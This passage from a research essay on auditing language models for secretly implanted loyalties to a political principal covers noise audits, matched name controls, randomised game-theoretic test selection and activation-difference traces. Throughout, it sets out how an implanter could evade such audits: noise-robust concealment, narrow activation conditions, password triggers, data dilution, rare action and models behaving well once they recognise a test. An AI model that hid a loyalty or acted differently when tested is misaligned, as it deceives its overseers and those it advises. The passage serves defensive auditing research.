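by drawing new noise at every training step. This needs no special skill. Developers have long used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, to make models more robust.

The high number of dimensions in a model's activations favours the implanter here. Suppose that concealment depends on one direction among 8,192 dimensions, and that it fails only if noise pushes the activations at least 3 units the wrong way along that direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension has a total length of about 90, but only about one draw in 740 pushes the activations that far the wrong way. Nearly all of the noise disturbs other things. If training raises the safety margin from 3 to 6, the chance falls to about one in a billion. The auditor can bring it back to one in 740 by doubling the noise, but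 that also doubles the disturbance to everything else the model does.

Real concealment probably involves many directions, and the experiments with 100 draws suggest that some of it breaks much more easily than this. But the large number of possible seeds again gives little assurance, because training can make a break less likely under nearly all of them at once.

The auditor could also keep the kind of noise secret, choosing at the last moment between weights and activations, early and late layers, or added noise and dropout. This is worth doing because it takes little effort, but there are few sensible options. The noise must be strong enough to have an effect without ruining the model, so an implanter can train against a mixture of everything in that range.

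### Models that notice the noise

A model may not need to prepare its concealment to withstand noise if it can tell that somebody is disturbing it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether models can detect such disturbances, using eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models were right about 80 per cent of the time or more, and most reached a perfect score.

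The researchers then showed each model a single sentence and asked whether there had been any disturbance. Without any disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest noise that still let a model answer simple questions with at least 95 per cent accuracy, most said yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. Even with the noise, the models seldom said yes when asked, for instance, whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise had not just made them more likely to say yes to any question.

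Users' conversations normally contain no such noise, so noise can reveal a test to the model just as an artificial prompt can. Suppose a loyal model behaves well whenever it detects a disturbance, and detects disturbances at the rates just given. It would hold back by mistake in at most 12.6 per cent of real conversations, but in 95.9 per cent of the noisy tests that could otherwise expose it. The auditor would need about 24 times as many tests, and the noise would already have made the model less competent.

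Weak noise is harder to notice. With the weakest noise that Fornasiere and colleagues studied, no model reported a disturbance more than 16.2 per cent of the time. An auditor would like noise that is too weak to notice but strong enough to break concealment. Their experiments did not involve concealment, so they cannot show whether such a level exists. The level would also differ between models, since the strongest usable noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Mistral Small and 0.22 for Qwen3 32B.

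A model might well do worse in a real audit. In these tests, the question drew the model's attention to the disturbance, and the rest of the prompt was clean, so the model could compare the two. Noise in the weights would affect the whole conversation evenly, and Fornasiere and colleagues did not test it. However, according to the models' technical documentation, nobody had trained them to notice noise. Olmo could locate the disturbed sentence more often than chance before any training as an assistant, so an implanter would be building on an existing ability.

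A developer could run the model with some noise in ordinary service as well as in tests, so that the model could no longer infer a test from a disturbance. However, every user would then get slightly worse answers, and an implanter inside the company might control the noise setting.

### Random changes to the input

An auditor can change the input without access to the weights, and the changes can look entirely natural. For example, the auditor can shuffle the answers to a multiple-choice question. A model that can answer the question should pick the correct answer wherever it appears, so the position it picks should change with the order. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models instructed to underperform tend to pick certain positions instead.

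An implanter can probably train the model not to show this sign. Taylor and colleagues' red team made Cedar imitate a weaker model's answer probabilities, and a good enough imitation would react to shuffling as the weaker model does.

Rewording a request at random is more natural still, but it has a general problem that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out for a related defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Randomised smoothing protects a classifier from slightly altered images by adding noise to an input many times and combining the answers. It relies on the model being right about most inputs near the original. Someone who builds the model can prevent this by corrupting its answers to every input near a chosen one, which barely affects average accuracy. Similarly, a civil servant's request for advice about a hospital closure remains one however it is reworded, so the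 minister's model will slant its answer to every version.

### Where random inputs provably work

For some functions, an auditor can escape the neighbourhood altogether. Take a function that is supposed to be linear, so that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), with arithmetic that wraps around at some number, like the hours on a clock. Suppose that an implanter has corrupted a fraction *e* of its inputs, and that the auditor wants the correct value at *x*, which may be one of them. The auditor does not ask for *f*(*x*). Instead, the auditor draws *r* at random from all possible inputs and calculates

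*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

If both values are correct, their difference is the true *f*(*x*). Because *r* is equally likely to be any input, *x* + *r* is too, whatever *x* is. Each query therefore hits a corrupted input with probability *e*, and the answer is right with probability at least 1 − 2*e*.

Suppose the true function is 7*x* modulo 1,009, and the implanter has changed *f*(5) from 35 to 0. The auditor draws *r* = 300 and asks for *f*(305), which is 117, and *f*(300), which is 82. The difference is 35, the correct value of *f*(5). The implanter could have spoiled this draw by corrupting *f*(305), but another draw would have used different inputs.

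With *e* at 1 per cent, one trial fails at most 2 per cent of the time. If the auditor makes nine independent trials and takes the majority answer, at least five must fail for the result to be wrong. The chance of that is at most

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 5 to 9,

or about 4 in 10 million. Hedging does not help the implanter. To have an even chance of spoiling the majority answer at *x*, the implanter would have to corrupt at least a quarter of all inputs, and an auditor who checked 11 random inputs against correct values would then find an error about 96 per cent of the time.

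Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this kind of self-correction in 1990 to get reliable answers from faulty programs. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to machine-learning models from an untrusted supplier. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. Their method likewise works against backdoors that no efficient test can find. The model has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few random examples. The user also has to assume that the true function is of a suitable kind, and any such method needs an assumption about the true function.

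The guarantee weakens quickly as the functions become more realistic. For linear functions of *n* ordinary numbers within a bounded region, *x* + *r* may fall outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose two random points on a line through *x*, each equally likely, on its own, to be anywhere in the region. They extrapolate from the model's answers at these points to estimate the answer at *x*, repeat this several times and take the median. The number of queries does not grow with *n*, but the errors do. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the truth when *n* is 100, the basic version needs a model accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree *d*, errors can grow by a factor of roughly (*nd*²)ᵈ, which is about 700 million when *n* is 100 and *d* is 3, ignoring constants.

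A language model's advice lacks the structure this method needs. The method requires an exact rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others, and each of those other questions has to look like a random draw from everything people ask. An auditor can't work out whether a minister should close a hospital by combining the model's replies about a recipe and a tax return. Questions similar enough to constrain the answer, such as rewordings, are also similar enough to meet the same activation condition. Language models do perform some tasks with the required structure, such as addition, but an auditor can check sums with a calculator instead.

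Goldwasser and colleagues see their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work for practical models. The closest thing to an exact rule for advice is that a fair answer should not change when another politician's name replaces the minister's. An auditor using this rule has to decide which names to swap.

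## Choosing which hidden loyalty to test for

Swapping the minister's name for another politician's reveals a hidden loyalty only if the auditor thinks to test for the minister. The choice of what to test for can therefore serve as the key of an audit. Each test starts from a hypothesis that names a principal, an activation condition and a behaviour. One hypothesis might be that the model serves the minister and slants its advice whenever a civil servant asks about a pending decision.

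Only the implanter knows which loyalty the model has, and only the auditor knows which loyalties the audit will cover. If the auditor's list leaves out the true principal, the audit will probably find nothing. Even if the list includes it, the test could still miss the loyalty.

### What an auditor gains from knowing the principal

Lamerton and Roger measured how much each part of a hypothesis helps an auditor. They audited their loyal models at five levels of auditor knowledge, using five techniques with prompts written in advance. The techniques were asking the model directly, supplying the first words of its answer, supplying the first words of its apparently private notes, having it continue plain text, and having it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and they ran each prompt three times, which produced 30 completions for every combination of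 technique, model and level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | 33% |

The 17 per cent is five answers out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Over all five techniques, only 3.3 to 6.0 per cent of the three main models' answers at level 4 revealed the loyalty. The zeros are fairly reliable because each model gave 150 answers at each level. Zero detections in 150 answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for 30 answers.

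The auditor did no better at level 3 than at level 1, even though at level 3 it knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. That user had to hold extreme views that would help one particular politician, and an auditor can hardly play such a user without knowing which politician to support.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which adapts its questions to the model's replies, to audit each model 20 times at each level. Up to level 4, the loyal models scored about the same as untrained ones. At level 5, human reviewers found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of the conversations with the three main models.

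A real auditor would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Models under pressure often invent a secret loyalty, so for the prompts written in advance, an answer counted only if it showed the right politician, condition and behaviour. An AI judge flagged 106 answers, but people who knew the loyalty checked them by hand and confirmed only 71. An auditor at level 4 does not know the condition or the behaviour, so they would have trouble telling a real confession from an invented one.

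### Comparing the suspect with other names

Auditors can reduce this problem with matched controls, which are tests that differ only in the name of the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends them for any thorough evaluation, along with a prioritised list of principals and scenarios in which those principals' interests are at stake.

Lamerton and Roger's results show why an auditor needs a point of comparison. In Petri's audits at level 5, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking output in 14 of 20 conversations, while the loyal model of the same size did so in eight. The untrained model had no loyalty and was going along with extreme requests, but an auditor who looked only at its transcripts could easily have accused it of being loyal.

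To test whether the loyalty was specific to one politician, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. With the prompts written in advance, the true principal scored 18 per cent, or nine answers out of 50, and the others scored between 4 and 8 per cent. The margins of error overlap, but three of the four scores from Petri's audits differed in the same direction. At level 4, Petri's audits showed no meaningful difference between the names. So matched controls could confirm the loyalty if the auditor already knew when it would appear, but not if the auditor knew only whom it served.

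The method comes from research on discrimination. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites as an influence a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with equal qualifications but different names, and found substantially different callback rates. The paper also warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. This applies to politicians too, since replacing the minister with an opposition leader also changes the party, the record in office and the reputation. A model might favor the minister's hospital plan because the minister knows more about hospitals.

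One remedy is to run the same pair of names through another company's model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be uncorrelated across companies, because one principal is unlikely to have penetrated all of them. If every company's model prefers the minister, the preference most likely comes from something in the public record.

The auditor also has to decide how closely the control should resemble the principal. One version of Lamerton and Roger's model was less selective and also acted for politicians similar to the principal. It did so in nine of 17 conversations about one such politician, and in none of 11 about a less similar figure. If the auditor had used the similar politician as the only control, most of the difference between the principal and the control could have disappeared.

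A matched pair can also give the test away. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gave models sets of job applicants who differed only in a demographic attribute, and the models rated them all equal. They did the same when the applicants differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. When asked, the models described even the irrelevant version as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The ties might therefore reflect the identical qualifications or the models' recognition of the test. An applicant's position in the set did affect the verdicts. An auditor of the minister's model should put the two names in separate conversations and keep the rest of the format the same.

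*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a small trial of such a comparison at a hackathon in July 2026. One participant gave a model with a planted loyalty the same business and legal scenarios about two entities, changing only the name. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control company, but excused the target's market concentration and softened its advice on compliance. This was one person's weekend of work on one model, so it mainly shows that the comparison is easy to make.

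### An audit that did not need to guess

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind auditing game that had a much better result, although the auditors started without any hypothesis. A red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. Haiku had learned of 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and had also learned never to admit its motive.

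Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to a representative sample of the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had no such access, did not. The data contained a small set of documents about the 52 errors. Once a team found these documents, it could read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. In the quickest team, one researcher found them in 90 minutes by looking at which internal features were active when the model processed text about an AI with concerning behaviours. Simply searching the data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well.

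The objective was also far easier to notice than a narrow loyalty. It affected ordinary requests, so auditors who chatted with the model saw odd behaviour, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. After an initial period, the organisers gave each team one of the 52 behaviours to explain. In the auditing game *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the auditors began with almost no information but also received hints about the undesired behaviour, which they used to refine their search.

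Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. Still, the comparison with Lamerton and Roger's results suggests that training data can replace a good guess about the principal. In the minister's case, the auditor would have to get that data from the company where the implanter is a technical lead, and the implanter might remove the incriminating part first. An auditor without reliable data has to work from a list of suspects.

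### Searching a list of suspects

If there are *N* equally likely principals and the auditor can test *k* of them, a random choice includes the true one with probability *k*/*N*. With 200 principals and 20 tests, that is 10 per cent. The chance of detecting the loyalty is at most this high, because the test of the true principal may fail.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why testing each name takes so much work. An auditor can check a suspected backdoor trigger by entering it and looking at the output, but checking a suspected loyalty requires a collection of scenarios in which the principal has something to gain, and enough runs to separate favouritism from random variation. However, the list of plausible principals is finite, whereas a trigger could be almost anything.

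The auditor also has to search the possible activation conditions. Lamerton and Roger point out that a full search has to cover every combination of principal and condition, and they suggest about 20 Petri runs for each. With 200 principals and ten conditions, that is 40,000 runs, about 19 times the number of conversations in Anthropic's automated audits. An auditor limited to 2,000 runs can test 100 of the 2,000 combinations and has a 5 per cent chance of including the right one. That chance is the same whether the auditor tests 20 principals under five conditions each or ten principals under all ten.

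These odds improve if a loyalty survives from one version of the model to the next and the auditor makes a new random draw of 20 names for each audit. After seven versions, the chance that at least one audit included the true principal is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because the company can then dismiss the attacker and the authorities can prosecute. It concedes that a foreign state is harder to shut out.

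### Giving more weight to higher stakes

An auditor has no reason to treat all 200 principals alike, because a loyalty to a head of government could do far more damage than one to a junior engineer. But if the auditor tested only the most dangerous principals every time, an insider who serves anyone else would know that the audit posed no threat.

Security planners face the same difficulty. In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) note that attackers can exploit predictable deployments of police officers, dog teams and checkpoints. Los Angeles International Airport adopted a system that randomizes deployments, using game theory to set the probabilities. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a theory that applies similar reasoning to inspectors with limited resources who check someone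 with a motive to cheat.

Let *L*ᵢ be the damage that a loyalty to principal *i* would do if the audit missed it, and *c*ᵢ the probability that the auditor tests for it. Assume for now that a test always finds the loyalty. The expected loss is then

(1 − *c*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ.

The auditor minimizes the worst case by choosing probabilities that make this loss the same for every principal. If the loss were higher for one principal, the auditor could lower the worst case by shifting some probability to that principal.

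Take three principals with stakes of 10, 5 and 5, and an auditor who can test for only one of them. If the common loss is *v*, then *c*ᵢ = 1 − *v*/*L*ᵢ. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so

3 − *v*(1/10 + 1/5 + 1/5) = 1,

which gives *v* = 4. The auditor should test for the first principal with probability 0.6 and for each of the others with probability 0.2.

| Probabilities of testing | Expected losses | Worst case |
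|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.7, 3.3, 3.3 | 6.7 |
| In proportion to stakes: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5, 3.75, 3.75 | 5 |
| Always the first: 1, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Equal losses: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

A fourth principal with a stake of 2 should get no tests, because even an untested loyalty to that principal would cause a loss of less than 4.

The best testing probabilities depend on how reliable the tests are. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) studies inspections that can fail, with a different detection rate in each place, and belongs to a line of work in which the chance of detection enters the loss directly. If a test finds a loyalty with probability *δ*, the loss becomes (1 − *δc*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ. With *δ* at 0.8, the best probabilities in the example are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. With *δ* at 0.5, about the rate at which Petri exposed Lamerton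 and Roger's models at level 5, the auditor should always test for the first principal, because a weak test leaves so much risk in the most dangerous case that no testing can be spared for the others.

The auditor can publish these probabilities. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes homeland security strategies in which the defender's policy must be random and announced. The announcement shows an attacker that no target is safe to attack, while the actual choice stays secret. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that in a large class of such games, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who observes the probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who cannot. The main condition is that the defender can always choose to protect fewer targets, and an auditor who tests names one at a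 time meets it. Such an auditor therefore does not need to know whether the implanter has seen the probabilities. The result can fail if the attacker strikes several targets at once, as an implanter would by planting several loyalties.

These games also assume that the attacker chooses a target after studying the defence, but the technical lead in the minister's case already has a principal and can decide only whether to go ahead. If no insider could react to the audit, and the auditor knew how likely each loyalty was, the best plan would be to test the names with the highest product of probability and stakes, without any randomness. Randomness is useful because insiders can react, and those who serve a principal the auditor never tests for have more reason to go ahead.

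Estimates of the stakes are rough judgements. An auditor could start from the ranking in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which puts senior officials of rival and allied states and the leaders of AI companies at the top, and technical insiders, a much larger group, below them.

### What the implanter can and cannot change

An implanter will find it harder to hedge against the auditor's choice of principal than against the other candidates for a key. Someone who works for a minister gains nothing by making the model loyal to a different politician who is less likely to be on the auditor's list. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a related point when it calls the specific principal a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

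The implanter can disguise the principal to some extent. The model could favour the minister's party or policies instead of the minister, so that swapping the name would change nothing. It could also favour several other politicians slightly, which would make them unsuitable as matched controls. But both disguises would serve the implanter less well, because the model would use part of its influence to help people the implanter doesn't work for.

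Narrowing the activation condition is much easier. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), evaluators can easily detect a broad political bias by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. A model that inserts subtle vulnerabilities only after recognising a US government codebase is harder to catch. In Lamerton and Roger's Petri audits, auditors who knew the principal but not the condition could not tell the loyal models from untrained ones.

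Each detail added to the condition multiplies the auditor's work. If a condition specifies the user's job, the topic, the type of document and the language, with five options for each, there are 625 possible conditions. With 200 principals, there are 125,000 combinations, and an auditor who can test 100 of them has a 0.08 per cent chance of including the right one. But if conversations are spread evenly over the 625 conditions, the model can help the minister in only one in 625 of the conversations where it could have helped before.

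A clever implanter would keep the conversations that matter most, so the principal's loss may be much smaller than these numbers. A few decisions might determine the minister's career. But the auditor can make the same judgement and focus on the conditions where a loyalty would be most valuable, such as requests from senior officials about decisions that could bring the minister down.

The extreme case is a loyalty that appears only after a password is entered. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* acknowledges that an auditor may never find an arbitrary password, although audits after release could help. Such a loyalty needs someone to enter the password, so it can't influence a civil servant whose conversations no accomplice can reach.

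### Sealing the list and counting the comparisons

An auditor who tries many names and reports only the most suspicious result can make almost any model look disloyal. To prevent this, the auditor should write down the hypotheses, the controls, the number of runs and the threshold for an accusation before running any test. The auditor can then publish a commitment to this list, such as a hash, and reveal the list after the audit, so the developer can check that the names were not chosen to fit the results. There are only 53,130 ways to choose five names from 25, so an implanter could hash them all and find the match. To prevent that, the auditor has to add a long random string to the list before hashing it.

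*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of fixing the threshold beforehand. The researchers wanted to use only *AuditBench* models that clearly showed their documented behaviour, so they preregistered two criteria. A model had to show the behaviour on more than 50 per cent of prompts designed to elicit it, and its rate had to exceed that of an untrained control by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Only seven of the 13 models passed, although the researchers knew what behaviour to look for. With thresholds this strict, an auditor would miss many subtle loyalties even after choosing the right hypothesis.

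A lower threshold produces more false accusations, especially when the list of names is long. An auditor might run 50 tests per name and flag any name with at least seven loyal-looking answers. If the true principal gets such an answer 18 per cent of the time and every other name 6 per cent of the time, in line with Lamerton and Roger's matched controls, this rule catches the true principal 82 per cent of the time and flags each innocent name 2.9 per cent of the time. But in an audit of 20 innocent names, the chance of flagging at least one is 44 per cent. With 200, the auditor should expect to flag about six.

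The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent with 200 names, the auditor allows each name a risk of 0.025 per cent.

| Names tested | Answers needed out of 50 | True principal caught | Answers needed out of 200 | True principal caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 82% | 19 | over 99.9% |
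| 20 | 10 | 41% | 23 | over 99% |
| 200 | 11 | 28% | 26 | 98% |

Because of the correction, a search of the whole list is rather weak with 50 runs per name. The search works well with 200 runs per name, but that requires 40,000 runs in total.

A two-stage search needs far fewer runs, about 11,400 in total. The auditor first runs 50 tests on each of the 200 names and keeps those with at least seven loyal-looking answers. That leaves about six innocent names and, 82 per cent of the time, the true principal. The auditor then runs 200 fresh tests on each remaining name and requires at least 22 loyal-looking answers. The search finds the true principal about 82 per cent of the time and accuses an innocent name about 3 per cent of the time. The second stage must not reuse the first 50 results, because the names were selected for scoring high on them. The sealed plan should set out both stages,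 so that the auditor can't decide to retest only after an inconvenient result.

The 18 and 6 per cent figures come from tests in which the auditor knew the activation condition. An auditor who has to guess it should expect a smaller difference and need more runs. The calculation also leaves out differences among innocent names. If the model gives loyal-looking answers about a popular politician 15 per cent of the time for innocent reasons, more runs will confirm the difference without explaining it. The auditor has to find out why the model's answers favour that politician, for example by checking whether another company's model does the same.

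## How far an implanter can prepare for every likely draw

The implanter can study every audit that might come and prepare the model for as many as possible, whichever part of the audit the auditor keeps secret. How well this works depends mainly on how many audits each preparation covers.

### The hedging game

The auditor moves first and publishes an audit distribution *D*. The implanter reads it and chooses a model *M*. Then the auditor makes the draw *r*. As before, *s*(*M*, *r*) is 1 if the audit exposes the model and 0 if it does not, so the probability of exposure is

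*p*(*M*) = Σ *D*(*r*) × *s*(*M*, *r*), summed over all possible draws.

An implanter who cared only about passing would submit a model with no loyalty at all. The real choice is among the models that serve the principal well enough to be worth the risk. Call this set *U*. The lowest detection probability that the implanter can achieve is then

*v*(*D*) = min *p*(*M*), over all models *M* in *U*,

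and the auditor wants the distribution that makes *v*(*D*) as high as possible.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a finite number of options, and each may choose at random. In such a game, both sides' best plans guarantee the same value, *v*. Here, the auditor has a distribution over audits that catches every model in *U* with probability at least *v*, and the implanter can pick a model at random from *U* so that no audit catches it with probability above *v*.

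The auditor therefore loses nothing by publishing the distribution, as with the airport patrols in security games. An implanter who knows the distribution still can't reduce the risk below *v*.

The theorem also shows when the secret draw is useless. If *v* is zero, no audit catches any model the implanter might pick, so each of those models passes every audit. If no model in *U* passes every audit, each one fails at least one, and an auditor who picks evenly among *N* audits has at least a 1 in *N* chance of catching it. This minimum is 5 per cent for 20 audits but practically zero for 2¹²⁸.

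These calculations assume that the implanter finds the best model in *U*. A real implanter has limited time and computing power and may have to settle for a worse one.

### Twenty audits and 15 preparations

Suppose that the auditor has 20 possible audits, that each needs its own preparation, and that the implanter has time for 15. If all 20 are equally likely, one draw catches the model 25 per cent of the time. If the auditor draws five different audits, the model escapes only when all five are among the 15, which has a probability of

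(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) × (12/17) × (11/16) ≈ 0.19.

Five draws therefore catch it 81 per cent of the time, and 16 draws always do.

The auditor should give every audit the same chance of being drawn. If five audits had a 10 per cent chance each and the other 15 split the remaining 50 per cent equally, the implanter would prepare for those five and ten of the others. A single draw would then catch the model only 17 per cent of the time.

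If one preparation covers all 20 audits, drawing one, five or all 20 of them never catches the minister's model. This would happen if every audit were a set of questions from anonymous members of the public, which the model answers honestly.

Most real cases probably lie in between. The 20 audits might be five versions each of four basic tests, where preparing for one version also covers the other four. Three preparations would then protect the model as well as 15 did before, and a fourth would protect it completely. If the auditor replaced the five versions of each test with five billion, the draw would need about 30 more random bits, but the implanter would still need only four preparations.

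The difficulty of preparing for every likely draw therefore depends on how many audits need separate preparation, and hardly on the number of random bits in the draw. An auditor with four basic tests should first pick one of the four at random, then a version of it. If one test had a million versions and another had ten, an auditor who sampled evenly from all the versions would almost never draw the test with ten.

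### Does one preparation cover many audits?

To test how far an implanter could prepare, an auditor can train a practice model to pass some of the audits and then run the others on it. If the model passes those too, those audits add little to the key.

Existing results are mixed. Preparation is hardest against random self-correction for linear functions, where an implanter has to corrupt a large share of all inputs to spoil a single answer. The randomised detector of Xu and colleagues is an intermediate case. Preparing for one draw helped the attacker against another, but did not make the model safe from detection. The outlook is worse for private probes, since McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, found that models trained to evade some probes can also evade probes that were not used in training.

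*AuditBench* provides an example of each kind. Its training against confession carried over to new prompts of the same type, so new wording added little to the key. But the training did little against a different type of test. When the investigator agent could use batches of plain-text continuations on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the weaker training and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. The training material consisted of prompts and reply openings that had drawn confessions in chat, which may be why it gave the models little protection outside that format.

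An implanter could still avoid this test by implanting the behaviour through example conversations, since no tool helped the agent much against such models after the stronger training. So the number of separate preparations an implanter needs depends on both the auditor's tests and how the implanter builds the model.

### The price of a rarer behaviour

Hedging has a cost, and the most obvious one is that the model must hold back more often. Suppose that an auditor samples *n* conversations from realistic use and that the model can't tell them from live ones. To keep the risk of detection at 5 per cent, the implanter needs

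(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95,

where *p* is again the rate of recognisable disloyal acts per conversation. This gives *p* ≈ 0.051/*n*, or one act in about 20*n* conversations. With a sample of 100,000, the model may act once in about 2 million conversations. If it has ten million conversations a day, it can act about five times a day.

A fresh random sample can therefore limit how often a model acts on a loyalty, even if the sample fails to reveal it. But five well-chosen pieces of advice a day might be all the minister needs. The limit disappears if the model recognises the sampled conversations as a test, or if its slant is too subtle for the reviewer to notice.

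Lamerton and Roger measured what it takes to make a loyalty more selective. Their training data contained examples of loyal behaviour, as well as conversations in which the model should refuse because the condition was absent or the politician was the wrong one. They also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without these refusals.

| Share of conversations in which the model acted | With refusals in training | Without |
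|---|---|---|
| Right politician, condition met | 69.5% | 77% |
| Right politician, condition absent | 1.5% | 22% |
| Wrong politician, condition met | 0% | 19% |

The refusals eliminated nearly all the unwanted activity. They may also have reduced the activity the implanter wanted, from 77 to 69.5 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. The refusals made the model somewhat harder to catch, too. When Petri's auditors were given both the principal and the condition, they brought out the loyal behaviour in ten of 20 conversations with the selective version and 14 of 20 with the other version.

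Selectivity also takes a lot of training data. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the selective loyalty took 60,237 training conversations and still failed to appear in about three in ten opportunities.

### Little sign of lost capability

The available measurements provide little evidence that a model gets worse at its ordinary work when it has to pass many different audits. An auditor therefore may not be able to detect such a model by looking for an unexplained drop in performance.

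Lamerton and Roger measured how much their loyal models' next-token predictions differed from the originals' on ordinary conversations. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, stayed below 0.006 for all their main models. They had penalized such differences during training, and an implanter could do the same. McGuinness and colleagues also found only small losses on standard benchmarks.

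These models are fairly small, and each had only one kind of preparation. An implanter who has to prepare for probes, noise, realistic conversations and matched names at once may face a larger loss, but no one has measured this well. An auditor should not treat normal benchmark scores as evidence that nothing was implanted.

Hedging may weaken the loyalty more than the model's other abilities. Lamerton and Roger tried to make the loyal examples less conspicuous by diluting them with ordinary conversations, so that they made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the data. Each diluted version was trained on about 48,000 loyal examples, counting repeats. These versions acted on the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the conversations that met its condition, compared with 69.5 per cent for the undiluted version.

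### Traces of the preparation

Training that changes a model's behaviour also changes its activations, sometimes even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used these changes to work out what a model had learned without seeing its training data.

They ran the model and an earlier version of it on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier version's activations from the model's and averaged the differences. They then found the words that the average difference most resembled. They also added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it answered everyday questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista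 with text about baking cakes.

They gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 specially trained models. With five questions to each model and its earlier version, the agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without the activation differences had 50 questions and identified the aim in 39 per cent. Both agents did worse on the details, which they identified well in 30 per cent of cases with the activation differences and 1 per cent without them.

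This method needs an earlier version of the model, which the auditor would have to get from the developer. It doesn't have to be the version from just before the suspicious training. In a test on ten models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared each model with a version from before any chat-assistant training. This makes it harder for the technical lead to defeat the method by supplying a version that already contains the loyalty.

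Nobody had trained these 33 models to pass an audit, so the traces came from the implanted behaviour and not from hedging. But training a model to pass a particular kind of audit is often just as narrow and may leave similar traces.

An implanter can reduce the traces by mixing in unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer identify the aim reliably, but the models also tended to learn the false facts less well. The effect was strongest in a small Llama model, where the traces disappeared as soon as any unrelated text was added and belief in the false facts also fell.

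The training data can expose the implanter more directly. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training transcripts were. It could pick out poisoned examples even at the lowest concentration, though more of the transcripts it rated most worrying were then harmless. At a concentration of 3.125 per cent, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned example. Some of the hedging is itself evidence, because the conversations that teach the model when to refuse also concern the principal. This check, like any search of the training data, requires the auditor to receive all of it.

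### Spotting a randomly chosen trigger

All this evidence concerns particular models and tests, and a cleverer implanter might do better. Two bodies of theory address what any implanter or auditor could achieve. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game relatively favourable to the defender. The game involves functions with yes-or-no outputs and has four steps.

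1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
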